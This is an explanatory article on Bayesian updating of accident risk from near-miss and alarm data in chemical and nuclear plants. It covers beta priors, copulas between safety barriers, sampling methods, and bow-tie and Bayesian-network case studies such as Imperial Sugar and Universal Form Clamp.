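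People often disagree about near misses because they are making different comparisons. In the year with ten upsets, one of which got past the first response, the estimate was 0.00091. An eleventh upset would raise it to 0.00094 if the first response stopped it, 0.0013 if the second did, and 0.0026 if the interlock did. In the first case, the year still ends below the original 0.001. A manager who compares the end of the year with its start can therefore be right that a year of small near misses was reassuring. A safety officer who compares the same year with and without each near miss can also be right that each one was bad news.

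However, an upset stopped by the first barrier can lower the estimate if the engineers already know the upset frequency well from long experience, because one more upset then hardly changes that frequency. In these formulas, this happens when a+s for the upset frequency is larger than a+b+n for the first barrier.

The estimated probability of core damage also fell in Kalantarnia's nuclear test case. The two power losses of 1993 were near misses that the emergency equipment handled. The probabilities of her core damage sequences add up to about 14 in a million before the update and about 9 in a million after it, with the miscount included.

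### The barrier that hardly moves

In the worked example, one year of data lowered the interlock's estimated failure probability only from 1% to 0.99%, because the prior carries as much weight as 100 demands and there was one demand that year. Halving the estimate would take 100 demands without a failure, or about 230 years at the revised rate of 0.44 demands a year. The final accident frequency is proportional to the interlock's failure probability, so it depends on the prior almost as much after the update as before.

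Suppose three engineers agree on everything except how likely the interlock is to fail, and start with priors of Beta(1, 9), Beta(1, 99) and Beta(1, 999). After the same year of near misses, the first expects an accident about every 25 years, the second every 230 years, and the third every 2,300 years. The near misses have raised all three estimates of accident frequency by a factor of about four, but the engineers still disagree by almost as much as they did at the start.

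An accident would not settle the matter either. If, in the year with ten upsets, the one that reached the interlock had got past it and destroyed the reactor, the formulas would give a revised frequency of 0.0036, or one accident in 280 years. This is lower than the 0.0043 that the engineers got from the year with 20 upsets and no accident. Few engineers would accept that an accident in the first year was a one-in-280-years event. They would suspect that the interlock's failure probability was higher than any value the prior made plausible, or that the tree had left something out. A weaker prior would change more. Beta(0.1, 9.9) also has a mean of 1%, but one failure in one demand raises the mean to 10%, compared with 2% for Beta(1, 99).

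Seider's group met this difficulty in its own data. *Dynamic risk analysis using alarm databases to improve process safety* (2012) deals with a catalytic cracking unit whose override controllers and emergency shutdown systems rarely fail, so there is little data on their failures. Moskowitz says that the method works best for barriers that act often, and that estimates for the others need information from other sources. Meel and Seider used copulas, which are functions that link several probability distributions, so that data on barriers that act often could inform the estimates for those that rarely do.

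Tests also supply demands. *The Development of Dynamic Operational Risk Assessment in Oil/Gas and Chemical Industries* (Yang, 2010) revises generic reliability figures with a plant's own test data. Monthly tests of the interlock would supply the 100 successes in a little over eight years instead of 230, though the reservation about bench tests of a relief valve applies here too.

Moskowitz builds a better prior by simulation. He writes equations for the process, its controls and its alarms, and adds a model of how long operators take to respond. The program draws a disturbance of random size, simulates it many times with different response times, and records the fraction of runs in which the operators fail to avoid a shutdown. It repeats this for other disturbances. The mean m and variance v of these fractions determine a beta distribution with parameters a and b, where a+b = m(1−m)/v − 1.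 If the fractions averaged 1% with a standard deviation of 0.3%, the prior would carry as much weight as about 1,100 observed demands.

A prior this strong will outweigh anything that happens at the plant, so the model needs to be right. Moskowitz compared priors from four versions of the process model and five models of operators' response times, judging them against alarm data for the first response, which has enough data for a comparison. He then used what he learned from it to model failures of the second response. His reading of the fractions is also a problem, because they show how the failure probability differs between small and large disturbances, while the updating rule treats the beta distribution as uncertainty about one fixed probability. A narrow spread in the simulation might only mean that the simulated disturbances were alike.

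Ordinary simulation is also wasteful for rare events, because dangerous sequences last minutes or hours but occur years or decades apart, so a computer would spend nearly all its time simulating normal operation. Moskowitz borrowed a technique from molecular physics called transition path sampling. It starts with one simulated run that reaches the dangerous state, changes it slightly at random, and keeps the new runs that get there too. He tried it on a stirred reactor whose reaction gives off heat, and the runs that reached the dangerous state fell into two distinct groups. Engineers can use such groups to check whether the alarms would catch each kind of failure. Seider's group has since applied path sampling to a reactor that makes polystyrene (Sudarshan, Seider and colleagues, *Path-Sampling and Machine Learning for Rare Abnormal Events*).

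These simulations model the physics of the process and the behaviour of its operators. They can show how fast a temperature rises while an operator hesitates. They don't include an interlock relay that has corroded since the last inspection, so the probability that the interlock fails still has to come from tests, similar equipment elsewhere or judgement.

### Why the mean is not enough

For some purposes, the mean is the right number to report. An insurer who covers the plant for one year, for example, needs little more than the probability of an accident in that year. In the worked example, that probability is the mean, about 0.0043, however uncertain the engineers are about the true frequency.

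A company deciding whether the plant is safe enough needs the full distribution as well as the mean. If all four posteriors vary together, the true accident frequency has a 90% probability of lying between about one in 10,000 years and one in 60 years. The median is about one in 500 years, less than half the mean, because a small chance of a much higher frequency raises the mean. If the company's limit were one accident in 100 years, the mean would be well below it, but there would still be about an 11% chance that the true frequency exceeded it.

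About two-thirds of the uncertainty in the accident frequency (measured as the variance of its logarithm) comes from the interlock, and most of the rest comes from the second response. The upset frequency contributes about 2%, so a few years of interlock tests would narrow the range far more than another year of counting upsets, which would barely change it.

The mean alone isn't enough to continue the updating. An engineer who finds "interlock failure probability 1%" in a safety file can't tell whether it came from ten demands or a thousand, so they can't work out how far the next failure should move it. The file needs to contain a and b for each barrier, and the counts that produced them.

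## What can the record of one barrier say about another that has never failed?

The reactor's interlock faced one demand in the year of the worked example, and its estimated failure probability hardly changed. In the same year, the operators' first response faced 20 demands and their second faced four. If something that makes the operators unreliable also makes the interlock unreliable, the results of those 24 demands are evidence about the interlock too.

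Barriers on one site often share causes of failure. A maintenance team that neglects a tank's alarm has probably neglected its relief valve too, and the same crew answers a tank's first and second alarms. A power cut can silence an alarm and stop a motor-driven valve at once. The accident itself can also disable barriers, as at Waterford, where a fire in one transformer damaged the transformer that should have taken over. Ankur Pariyani, Warren Seider, Ulku Oktem and Masoud Soroush, in *Dynamic risk analysis using alarm databases to improve process safety*, add that in chemical plants process variables affect one another nonlinearly and operators' behaviour affects several barriers.

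### Independent failures and independent beliefs

*Bayesian Reliability Assessment of Legacy Safety-Critical Systems* (Popov, 2013) distinguishes two assumptions an engineer can make when he calls two barriers independent. One is that the barriers fail independently, so the chance of both failing is the product of their separate chances. The other is only that his uncertainties about the barriers are unrelated, so he learns nothing about one barrier from evidence about the other.

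Assuming that two barriers fail independently is more dangerous than starting with a poor estimate of how often they fail together, because data can't correct the independence assumption. Suppose two alarms guard the same tank, and in 100 overfills each fails 10 times, including 8 times when both fail. An engineer who assumes independence will estimate the chance of a double failure at about 10% × 10% = 1%, although the observed rate is 8%. If these rates continue, his estimate will still be 1% after 10,000 overfills and 800 double failures. If he instead estimates the probability of a double failure directly, even a poor starting value will move toward 8% as the records accumulate.

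The event trees in the previous section avoid this error because they count the second barrier's failures only on demands that the first barrier failed to stop. The second barrier's estimated failure probability therefore reflects any causes of failure the two share. But the counts for each barrier still update only that barrier's estimate. To use the operators' record to update the interlock's estimate, the engineer needs a joint prior, a single distribution over both failure probabilities.

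### A joint prior for the alarm and the valve

The storage tank's alarm was either sound, with a 1% chance of failing, or worn, with a 10% chance. Suppose its relief valve is also either clean, with a 0.5% chance of sticking, or corroded, with a 5% chance. Inspectors have looked at 900 such tanks and found 100 worn alarms and 100 corroded valves, with both faults in 60 of the tanks.

If valve and alarm faults were unrelated, only about 11 of the 900 tanks would have had both. The average valve sticks 1% of the time, as in the original tree. Then one tank overfills and its alarm stays silent. If all 900 alarms faced one demand each, an average of 18 would fail, and 6.4 of those would be on tanks with a corroded valve. The silent alarm therefore raises the chance that this tank's valve is corroded from 11% to 36%, and raises the valve's estimated failure probability from 1% to 2.1%, although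 the valve has faced no demand.

The effect on the rupture estimate is larger, because the alarm and the valve are now likely to be unreliable together. When the engineer treated their faults as unrelated, the silent alarm shortened the expected interval between ruptures from about 8,800 years to about 7,000. With the joint prior, it shortens the interval from about 7,700 years to about 3,000. The interval before the overfill is shorter with the joint prior because the engineer can't multiply the two average failure probabilities when his uncertainties about them are linked.

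These results depend on the inspectors having found both faults on 60 tanks. If they had found both on only 11, the number expected by chance, the silent alarm would have left the valve's estimate at 1%. If all 100 corroded valves had been on tanks with worn alarms, the estimate would have risen to 3%. An engineer with no inspection records has to guess where his tank falls between 1% and 3%.

### From conjugate priors to copulas

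Real failure probabilities can take any value between 0 and 1, so the engineer needs a continuous joint prior. Bier and Yi (1995), in *A Bayesian method for analyzing dependencies in precursor data*, used natural conjugate distributions, which are priors that keep the same form after an update, as the beta distribution does. The usual conjugate prior for two barriers that face the same demands is the Dirichlet distribution. It works like a record of imaginary demands sorted into four groups: both barriers worked, only the first failed, only the second failed, or both failed. Each new demand adds one to the count for its group.

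The Dirichlet distribution's imaginary record has a single length, so the engineer must be equally sure of both barriers. In the reactor example, the operators' prior is worth ten demands and the interlock's is worth a hundred, so no Dirichlet distribution can represent both. Popov cites earlier work in which conjugate priors for several components had unpleasant consequences.

Yi and Bier (1998), in *An application of copulas to accident precursor analysis*, used copulas instead, so that they could choose each barrier's prior separately and then link them. A copula joins separate distributions into one joint distribution. If F₁ and F₂ are the cumulative distributions of two failure probabilities X and Y, the joint distribution is

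P(X ≤ x and Y ≤ y) = C(F₁(x), F₂(y)).

The copula C takes two percentiles and gives the probability that both variables lie at or below them. For independent variables, C(u, v) = u × v. Because a copula works on percentiles, it can link quantities of very different sizes. In the reactor example, the prior median failure probability is about 7.4% for the operators' first response and 0.7% for the interlock. A copula with perfect positive dependence pairs these two medians, and pairs every other percentile of one with the same percentile of the other.

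Yi and Bier's example is a single safety system under normal and accident conditions. Its two failure probabilities will differ because an accident stresses the equipment, but they will almost certainly be correlated because the components are the same. The relief valve that passes its bench tests and then has to open on a fouled tank presents the same difficulty. A copula lets the tests count as partial evidence about how the valve will perform when it is needed. Yi and Bier demonstrated the method on hypothetical precursor data, so they showed how to do the calculation but did not test the answers against experience.

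### Why the choice of copula matters

Seider's group used two copulas in its later work. The normal copula converts each percentile into a value on the bell curve and links the values with a correlation, as in the familiar bivariate normal distribution. The other, named after Cuadras and Augé, has the formula

C(u, v) = min(u, v) × max(u, v)^(1−θ),

where θ runs from 0 for no dependence to 1 for perfect dependence.

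With θ = 0.5, C(0.9, 0.9) is 0.9 × √0.9, or 0.854, so the probability that both barriers are in the worst tenth of their priors is 1 − 0.9 − 0.9 + 0.854 = 0.054. Each barrier has a 10% chance of being that bad, so if one is, the chance that the other is too is about 54%. The table compares this with a normal copula that has the same rank correlation, 0.43, so the overall association between the two barriers' ranks is equally strong in both copulas.

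| If one barrier is among the worst | No dependence | Normal copula | Cuadras–Augé copula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of its prior | 10% | 29% | 54% |
| 1% of its prior | 1% | 10% | 50% |

The copulas differ most where both barriers are very bad, which is the case that leads to an accident, so ordinary operating data would rarely distinguish them. With θ = 0.5, the Cuadras–Augé copula also gives a one-in-three chance that the two barriers are at exactly the same percentile, and it's hard to think of a physical reason for that.

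### Passing the operators' record to the interlock

The table shows the reactor example recalculated with a normal copula linking the failure probabilities of the operators' first response, whose prior is Beta(1, 9), and the interlock, whose prior is Beta(1, 99). It gives the interlock's estimated failure probability after two different records of the first response, with no demands on the interlock.

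| Correlation | Before any data | First response fails 4 times in 20 | First response never fails in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 1% | 1.35% | 0.4% |
| 1 | 1% | 1.67% | 0.08% |

Four failures in 20 demands on one barrier raise the interlock's estimated failure probability by about a third at a correlation of 0.5. This seems reasonable if the engineer believes that plants with badly run control rooms also tend to have badly maintained interlocks.

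The right-hand column is harder to accept. At the same correlation, a hundred successes by the operators cut the interlock's failure probability to 0.4%, which would take about 150 successes by the interlock itself. The effect is this large because the operators' prior was vague. A hundred successes put the operators, on average, in the best 8% of what that prior allowed, and the copula then moves the interlock toward its own best percentiles. So if an engineer chooses Beta(1, 9) only because he knows little about the crew, the crew's record becomes very informative about the interlock, a relay in another cabinet.

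### Ten thousand alarms a day

Following Meel and Seider, Pariyani and colleagues applied copulas to a fluidised catalytic cracking unit at a large refinery. The unit, which breaks heavy oil into petrol and other light products, produced as many as 5,000 to 10,000 alarms a day, according to Oktem, Seider and colleagues (2013).

Their method first turns alarms into abnormal events. It uses Moskowitz's coloured zones, here called belts, and adds an orange belt between yellow and red. An event begins when the variable leaves the green belt and ends when it returns, and the worst belt the variable reached sets the event's severity. Fan, Seider and colleagues, in *Risk Analysis using Large Alarm Databases*, describe how they did this in a later study of a hydrogen-making unit at the gas company Air Liquide. Their program grouped the alarm records by process variable and then matched the start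 and end of each event.

Each event follows a path through an event tree. The cracking unit produced about a million paths over several months, according to *Dynamic risk analysis using alarm databases to improve process safety*. Most were identical, so the group stored each distinct path once, with a count of its occurrences. This made the calculation fast enough to run while the plant was operating.

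Oktem and colleagues report results for one key variable over 13 equal periods, averaging 142 abnormal events each. On average, the first operator response failed 7.4% of the times it was needed, the second 85%, and an automatic override controller 1.7%. If the controller failed, only the emergency shutdown remained. Multiplying these averages gives the approximate number of events that each barrier faced and stopped.

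| Barrier | Demands | Stopped |
|---|---|---|
| First operator response | 1,846 | 1,709 |
| Second operator response | 137 | 20 |
| Override controller | 116 | 114 |
| Emergency shutdown | 2 | 2 |

The second response's failure rate shows how much the barriers depend on each other. If the second response had failed as rarely as the first, about one event in 180 would have reached the red belt, but about one in 16 did. When the first response failed to correct a disturbance, the second usually failed too. Fan and colleagues' counts suggest the same pattern. Of 75,649 abnormal events, 5,409 went beyond the yellow belt, and 5,113 of those reached the red one. Oktem and colleagues conclude that the refinery should concentrate on keeping variables out of the orange belt, and this advice depends only on barriers with plenty of data.

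### Sampling the posterior

With a copula the posterior is no longer a beta distribution, so the group approximated it by sampling. It used the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which moves randomly among possible failure probabilities and visits the more probable ones more often. Suppose a response has failed 4 times in 20 and has a Beta(1, 9) prior. If the program is at 15% and proposes a random step to 20%, the posterior density there is 0.74 times as high, so the program moves there with probability 74% and otherwise stays at 15%. It always accepts a step to a more probable value. After many steps, a histogram of the visited values approximates the posterior.

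With several barriers, the program multiplies this ratio by the change in the copula's density, so a high value for one barrier makes a high value for its partner more likely to be accepted. Updating all the barriers in one step can be slow, because most such proposals are improbable. The group therefore updated the barriers one block at a time until the starting values no longer affected the result.

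### What the shutdown system gained

Oktem and colleagues call the shutdown system's failure probability "relatively uncertain" because they had so few data points, and their posterior covers most of the range from 0 to 0.8. They estimate that one abnormal event in 1,150 leads to a shutdown and one in 4,762 to an accident, which implies that the shutdown system would fail about 20% of the times it is needed.

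An engineer who started by treating every failure probability as equally likely, and then saw the barrier work on two demands, would have estimated a 25% chance of failure. So the data on nearly 2,000 abnormal events left the estimate close to that figure. The copula may have contributed something, but Oktem and colleagues do not report how much the estimate would change without it.

This problem also affects the accident estimate, which is about one accident in 31 periods. Since the group updated its estimates weekly, that is about one every seven months from a single variable. This rate is implausible for a working refinery, although the study was too short to rule it out, with no accidents in 13 weeks. If the shutdown system failed on 1% of demands, the same near misses would give an estimate of about one accident every 12 years.

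Oktem and colleagues also concluded that the unit met an industry standard. Safety integrity level 2 covers shutdown systems that fail between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 of the times they are needed. They compared this range with the probability that an abnormal event leads to a shutdown, about 1 in 1,000, which measures the barriers that act before the shutdown system. They estimated that the shutdown system itself fails about 20% of the times it is needed, which is 20 times the upper limit for that level.

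### Where the strength of the link comes from

Fan and colleagues chose the normal and Cuadras–Augé copulas because these can represent any pairwise correlation between the barriers. They add that the dependence matrix, which holds those correlations, lets data on one variable inform the estimates for the others, which matters most where data are scarce. These are good reasons to use a flexible copula, but they don't establish how strong the correlations are. The model of the cracking unit needs ten correlations, one for each pair among the four barriers and the rate of abnormal events.

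A plant can't easily measure these correlations. Its interlock and its operators have one pair of true failure probabilities, and a correlation can't be estimated from a single pair, however long the plant runs. Weekly results might show whether the operators' two responses get better and worse together, but a shutdown system with two demands in 13 weeks has no weekly failure rate to compare. The inspectors in the tank example could estimate the correlation only because they had looked at 900 tanks.

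Engineers can use data to choose a copula. *Dynamic Multivariate Loss and Risk Assessment of Process Facilities* (Hashemi, 2016) uses copulas to combine the financial losses from several process variables, and selects among them with a criterion that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. Fitting a copula requires many pairs of observed values, which exist for losses but not for the reliability of a shutdown system.

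The alternative is expert judgement, but Popov calls it "really very hard" to quantify how a change of belief about one component should change the belief about another. His example has four components, which can succeed or fail in 16 combinations. The 16 probabilities must sum to one, so a full prior covers 15 of them. He considers it far from obvious whether a full model with a poor prior is better than a simple model that leaves out some of the dependence. His solution is to model the same part of the system both coarsely and in detail, then use the detailed model to correct the coarse one. On invented data, the corrected predictions were often, but not always, more accurate.

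Oktem and colleagues describe the automatic shutdown as an independent system, and engineers keep it separate so that whatever causes the operators to fail won't also disable it. If they succeed, the operators' record is poor evidence about the shutdown system. The correlation is hardest to justify for the shutdown system, where the engineers need it most. It is easiest to justify between the two operator responses because they share a crew, but both already have data.

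An engineer should at least repeat the calculation with different correlations, as in the reactor table. If the interlock's estimate ranges from 0.08% to 1% given the same record, the safety file should include that range next to the estimate.

### Simulating the rare paths

Seider's group has since looked for the missing information in simulations. Moskowitz predicts failures of the second response from how quickly people respond to the first alarm. He also uses data from a barrier that is used often to learn about one used less often, but he states the mechanism connecting them: the same people respond to both alarms. Other engineers can check this against the plant's records.

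Sudarshan and colleagues argue that near-miss data may not give accurate probabilities for rare events, and that many disasters follow paths nobody thought of when listing the hazards. They simulate such paths with forward-flux sampling, which they adopted to overcome limitations of Moskowitz's transition path sampling. The program divides the route from normal operation to danger into stages. It runs the simulation until some runs cross the first boundary, saves the state of the process at each crossing, and starts new runs from there toward the next boundary. Multiplying together the fractions of runs that reach the next boundary at each stage gives the probability of the whole path.

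Simulating a route in stages can take far fewer runs than simulating it directly. Suppose a disturbance has a 1 in 100,000 chance of becoming dangerous. Direct simulation would need about 100,000 runs to produce one dangerous case. If the route has five stages, and a run has a 10% chance of getting through each one, 1,000 runs per stage would produce about 100 crossings at every boundary, for 5,000 runs in all.

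The polystyrene reactor is a demanding test because it operates at an unstable point and stays steady only if the coolant is constantly adjusted. Sudarshan and colleagues added random noise to the concentration of styrene in the feed, which occasionally pushed the reactor into an unsafe or unreliable region. At each saved crossing, they calculated the probability that the reactor would go on to the undesirable region. They trained a machine-learning model to predict this probability from the temperature and other process variables. An alarm based on the prediction sounds when several variables together become dangerous, even if none of them has crossed its own limit.

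They also simulated the alarms and the responses to them many times, and used Bayesian statistics to build a distribution for each alarm system's failure probability. If two barriers face the same simulated disturbance, modeling their dependence doesn't require a copula, because a fast temperature rise leaves less time for every response. But a simulation can only contain the causes its designers included. Random noise in the feed produces unexpected paths through the reactor's chemistry, but it would never produce the case where one technician had miscalibrated the sensors for both the alarm and the interlock.

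## What do bow-ties and Bayesian networks add?

The updates so far start from an upset and revise the failure probabilities of the barriers that should contain it. *Dynamic risk analysis using bow-tie approach* (Khakzad, Khan and Amyotte, 2012) also revises the probabilities of the upset's causes. It uses physical measurements to update the fault tree in its bow-tie, and counts of outcomes to update the event tree.

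Their example is the Imperial Sugar refinery in Georgia, where a dust explosion in February 2008 set off a second, much more destructive one. The first author's doctoral thesis, *Dynamic Safety Analysis using Advanced Approaches* (Khakzad Rostami, 2012), includes a version with the full calculations.

### Measuring a cause before it fails

The fault tree lists eight causes of a dangerous dust concentration, including worn machines, undersized filters and poor housekeeping. Two of them depend on things that instruments can measure.

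One is a blockage of sugar on the conveyor belt, which happens when sugar leaves the silo faster than the belt carries it. Khakzad Rostami assumes that the sugar's speed follows an exponential distribution with an average of 1.5 metres per second. The probability of a blockage is then e^(−belt speed/1.5), which is 26% at a belt speed of 2 metres per second and 7% at 4.

The other is a clogged dust pipe. Its time to failure follows a Weibull distribution, in which the chance of failure can grow with age. The typical life in years is e^(0.01 + 0.2V + 6.75d), where V is the air speed in metres per second and d is the pipe's diameter in metres. With V = 2 and d = 0.1, the typical life is about three years, and the pipe has a 17.8% chance of clogging in its first year. Raising the air speed to 6 metres per second lowers that chance to 5.7%.

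If a flow meter shows the air slowing from 6 to 2 metres per second, the engineer can triple the estimate of the clogging probability that day, without waiting for a pipe to clog. This step puts the new reading into a formula rather than using Bayes' theorem, so its accuracy depends on the formula, whose constants came from a handful of failure times. Khakzad Rostami concludes that the refinery should watch the air speed more closely than the belt speed. Above 6 metres per second, the expected loss he calculates stays below $30,000 at any belt speed, though his damage figures are illustrative.

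### Failures per year and failures per demand

The event tree has three barriers: an alarm for high dust concentration, measures to prevent ignition, and vents that should stop a first explosion from causing a second. Khakzad Rostami gives each barrier a yearly failure rate with a gamma prior, and updates it the same way engineers update the frequency of upsets. The alarm's prior has a mean of 0.349 failures a year and counts as much as observing about 0.9 failures in 2.5 years. He then supposes that the alarm failed seven times in four years. The revised rate is (0.9 + 7)/(2.5 + 4), or 1.207 a year with unrounded figures. The chance of at least one failure in a year rises from 29% to 70%. These counts are illustrative too.

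The formula ignores the near misses in which the alarm worked, so it gives 1.207 whether the dust built up ten times or 700. The method can also count one problem twice. If clogged pipes cause more dust build-ups, the fault tree raises the probability of a build-up, and the alarm also looks less reliable because it has had more chances to fail. The beta formula in Meel and Seider's method avoids this because it divides failures by demands.

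### Turning a bow-tie into a network

A bow-tie treats its two halves as independent once the unwanted event has happened. Khakzad, Khan and Amyotte (2013) remove this restriction by converting the bow-tie into a Bayesian network in *Dynamic safety analysis of process systems by mapping bow-tie into Bayesian network*. A Bayesian network is a graph in which each variable is a node, with arrows running to it from the variables that influence it. Each node has a table of its probabilities for every combination of states of the nodes that point to it.

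Every basic cause in the fault tree becomes a node with its own probability. Each gate becomes a node whose table contains only zeros and ones, so the output of an OR gate has probability 1 whenever at least one cause is present. Each barrier becomes a node that either works or fails. A final node lists the end states. The engineer adds one called "safe" for the case in which the unwanted event never happens, because the bow-tie's event tree begins only after that event.

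The engineer draws an arrow from one barrier to another only if the second barrier's failure probability depends on whether the first one worked. In the storage tank, the operator misses far more overfills when the alarm is silent, so there is an arrow from the alarm to the operator. The relief valve sticks equally often whether or not the alarm sounds, so it needs no arrow from the alarm. The same rule covers arrows from the unwanted event to the barriers. If a petrol leak generates static electricity, the leak makes ignition more likely, so it needs an arrow to the ignition barrier.

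An event tree can already handle the link between the alarm and the operator, since the operator comes later in the sequence. It can't handle a cause that appears on both sides of the bow-tie. Suppose the tank can overfill because the level gauge sticks (a 6% chance each year) or because a delivery is too large and nobody checks (4%), and the alarm reads from the same gauge. The bow-tie multiplies the 9.8% chance of an overfill by the 0.114% chance that an overfill ends in a rupture, which gives one rupture in about 9,000 years. But a stuck gauge also silences the alarm, and an overfill with a silent alarm has a 0.8% chance of ending in a rupture. Adding an arrow from the gauge to the alarm changes the estimate to one rupture in about 1,900 years.

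Khakzad Rostami found a similar effect in a model of offshore drilling. A kick is an unwanted flow of fluid from the rock into the well, and it can grow into a blowout if the crew doesn't notice or can't contain it. In the model, poor cementing makes a kick more likely and also weakens the casing that has to hold it, and the same density meter is used both to mix the drilling mud and to detect kicks. The probability of a blowout was 2.55 in a million in the bow-tie and 4.60 in a million in the network, which included these shared causes.

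Networks can also have nodes with more than two states. In another of his examples, the operator fails to close a valve 100% of the time if the alarm stays silent, 7% if it sounds falsely and 1% if it sounds correctly.

A network still includes only the dependencies its builder draws. The drilling model has four devices that can close the well, each with a failure probability of about 1 in 10,000, and it includes no shared cause of failure for them. The chance that all four fail is therefore about 1 in 10^16, so nearly all the blowout probability comes from the casing. When Khakzad Rostami updates the network on a blowout, the probability that the casing failed rises from 0.02% to 97.5%, while the probabilities for the closing devices hardly change. Adding one fault in the devices' common control system could give a very different answer.

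### Working back from an accident

The 2013 paper uses an accident at Universal Form Clamp in Bellwood, Illinois, on 14 June 2006. A mixture of heptane and mineral spirits boiled in an open heated tank, and the vapour spilled over the rim and ignited. One person died and two were injured. The temperature control had not shut off the steam, and the exhaust ventilation's fan belt had broken.

In the model, vapour overflows only if the automatic temperature control, the operator's manual check and the ventilation all fail. Khakzad Rostami's inputs give the following probabilities.

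| System | Probability of failure | Likeliest culprit | Chance that it alone was to blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic temperature control | 25.5% | pneumatic control unit | 74% |
| Operator's check and manual valve | 8.9% | infrared thermometer | 51% |
| Exhaust ventilation | 7.5% | fan belt | 65% |

The three failure probabilities multiply to a 0.17% chance of an overflow. If an overflow happens, all three systems must have failed, and the network can be used to work out which parts were probably responsible. Khakzad Rostami calls this "probability updating". He enters one observed outcome, a fire with moderate damage and few deaths, and calculates the most probable combination of causes. This is a failure of the pneumatic unit, the thermometer and the fan belt together, with a probability of 74% × 51% × 65%, or 24%. Investigators could check those parts first, but some other combination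 would be responsible in about three cases out of four.

The US Chemical Safety Board also found that the ventilation couldn't have coped with so much vapour even with its belt intact. In the model, inadequate ventilation has a 1.5% probability. Setting this to 100% removes the ventilation as a barrier and raises the probability of an overflow thirteenfold, to 2.3%.

### Adapting the tables to a record

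Probability updating explains one event without changing the network's tables, whereas "probability adapting" revises the tables as a record of events accumulates. *Sequential updating of conditional probabilities on directed graphical structures* (Spiegelhalter and Lauritzen) introduced the method, showing how to treat the table entries as uncertain and revise them case by case. *aHUGIN* (Olesen, 1992) describes an extension of the network program HUGIN that does this. Khakzad Rostami used a later version of HUGIN.

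Counting failures is harder in a network than in an alarm log, because an outcome may not reveal which part failed. One common solution is to count a fraction of a failure for each possible cause, equal to the probability that it failed. Suppose the fan belt's 5% failure probability is given the weight of ten observations, or half a failure in ten. If there is an overflow and the probability that the belt failed is 67%, the engineer adds 0.67 of a failure and one observation. The new estimate is 1.17/11, or 10.6%. Inspecting the belt would have moved the estimate to 13.6% if it was broken and 4.5% if it was intact.

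Without such inspections, the method tends to confirm its starting values. The pneumatic unit has the highest prior failure probability in its system, so the method attributes each overflow mostly to that unit and raises its estimated failure probability further. A long record of overflows will make the temperature control look unreliable, which may be correct, but the record contains little information about which part to replace.

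### The accident that never happened

Khakzad Rostami adapted the Universal Form Clamp network to four hypothetical years of operation. The worst outcome is a fire in which the sprinklers and the alarm both fail, with a prior probability of 1.75 in 100 million. This fire never occurs in the four years, but its estimated probability rises by four orders of magnitude. Although ten thousand times the prior is still only about 1 in 5,700, he concludes that the fire "can be expected in the near future" unless the safety measures improve.

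For the first two years he writes out the evidence in full: four overflows that did not ignite and one fire that the sprinklers and alarm handled. For the fourth year he describes another overflow without ignition and a fire in which the alarm failed. Vapour escaped in all seven events. The network also has a "safe" state for when no vapour escapes, but the evidence he writes out does not include it.

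Suppose the tank heats one batch on each of 250 working days a year, and five of the 500 batches in the first two years overflow. The table shows the estimated probability of overflow per batch, with and without counting the safe batches. Both estimates treat the overflow as a single event with a beta prior.

| Weight of the prior | Before any data | Five overflows only | Five overflows and 495 safe batches |
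|---|---|---|---|
| 10 batches | 0.17% | 33% | 1.0% |
| 100 batches | 0.17% | 4.9% | 0.9% |
| 1,000 batches | 0.17% | 0.7% | 0.4% |

As batches accumulate, the estimated probability of an overflow moves toward the tank's true rate of 1% if the record includes the safe batches, but toward 100% if it contains only overflows. Omitting the safe batches matters most when the prior is weak, which is also when an engineer has the most to learn from the record.

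But they don't explain the whole increase. Even if an overflow became certain, the worst outcome would be about 600 times as likely as before, so another factor of about 17 must come from the barriers. The alarm is the most likely source. Its prior probability of failing in a fire was 0.13%, and in the hypothetical record it failed in one of the two fires. If the prior is given the weight of ten observed fires, that one failure raises the estimate to 8.4%, a 65-fold increase. Khakzad Rostami reports that the barriers' failure probabilities stayed level or fell, but those figures average over overflows with and without a fire.

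A rough reconstruction combines these effects by giving every probability a prior worth ten observations and entering the seven events. The worst outcome becomes about 16,000 times as likely, close to the published increase. If the engineer also enters the safe batches among the 1,000 run in the four years, it becomes about 260 times as likely. Most of the remaining increase comes from one invented alarm failure.

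The result also depends on what the 0.17% refers to, and the case study gives no unit. If it is the chance of an overflow per year, the evidence leaves out few safe years, but the record is hard to believe, because a tank expected to overflow about once in 600 years has overflowed seven times in four years. Counts this far above the prior would raise any Bayesian estimate by orders of magnitude, and a real plant would have shut the tank down long before the fourth year.

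The thesis also applies adapting to the drilling model. Five weeks of hypothetical precursors, such as pump and power failures, raised the estimated probability of a kick more than fourfold and that of a blowout more than sevenfold.

### Networks that count safe performance

Khakzad later helped to build a network that updates its estimates when no failures occur. Lee, Khakzad and colleagues (2022), in *An Approach to Update the Failure Rates of Safety Barriers*, modelled a pressure vessel at an ammonia plant. Its most critical device is a relief valve that staff inspect and pressure-test every four years. Their starting estimate of the valve's failure rate, based on generic industry data, was 4.35 per million hours. Records from three similar valves lowered it to 4.29. They then entered three four-year periods in which the vessel's own valve had no failures, and the estimate fell to 2.97.

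The expected interval between failures grew from about 26 years to 38. Lee and colleagues assume that a failed valve goes unnoticed for two years, half the test interval, so the chance that it will be stuck when needed falls from about 7% to 5%. They suggest that the generic rates may be too pessimistic for this plant. But twelve years without a failure is also compatible, at the 95% level, with one failure every four years, so the estimate still depends heavily on the generic data.

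Baksh, in a thesis at Khakzad's university, dropped the network's assumption that barriers fail in a fixed order and used event data from a real plant. Without that assumption, engineers can't infer the demands on one barrier from the failures of the one before it, so they have to record those demands.

*Real Time Risk Monitoring in a Processing System using Bayesian Networks* (Butt, 2019) uses instrument readings, like the air speed in the sugar refinery, instead of event counts. Butt's example is a reboiler, a heat exchanger that supplies vapour to a distillation column, which ruptured in 2013 at the Williams plant in Geismar, Louisiana. The network updated the estimated risk from flow readings as the process ran. Butt also estimated that a design based on the Chemical Safety Board's recommendations would have a 96% lower accident probability than the original. A network of this kind can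 warn operators about an unusual flow, but flow readings give no information about whether an untested valve would open.

Maintenance records could help with the untested valve. Ian Stanley, an engineer at Shell, describes a bow-tie that takes in records of repairs and planned maintenance from a plant's computer system and updates its probabilities by Bayesian learning. The work began as doctoral research, and he describes its use as pending. The planned maintenance records could be especially valuable if they include inspections that find nothing wrong, because incident reports leave out these successes.

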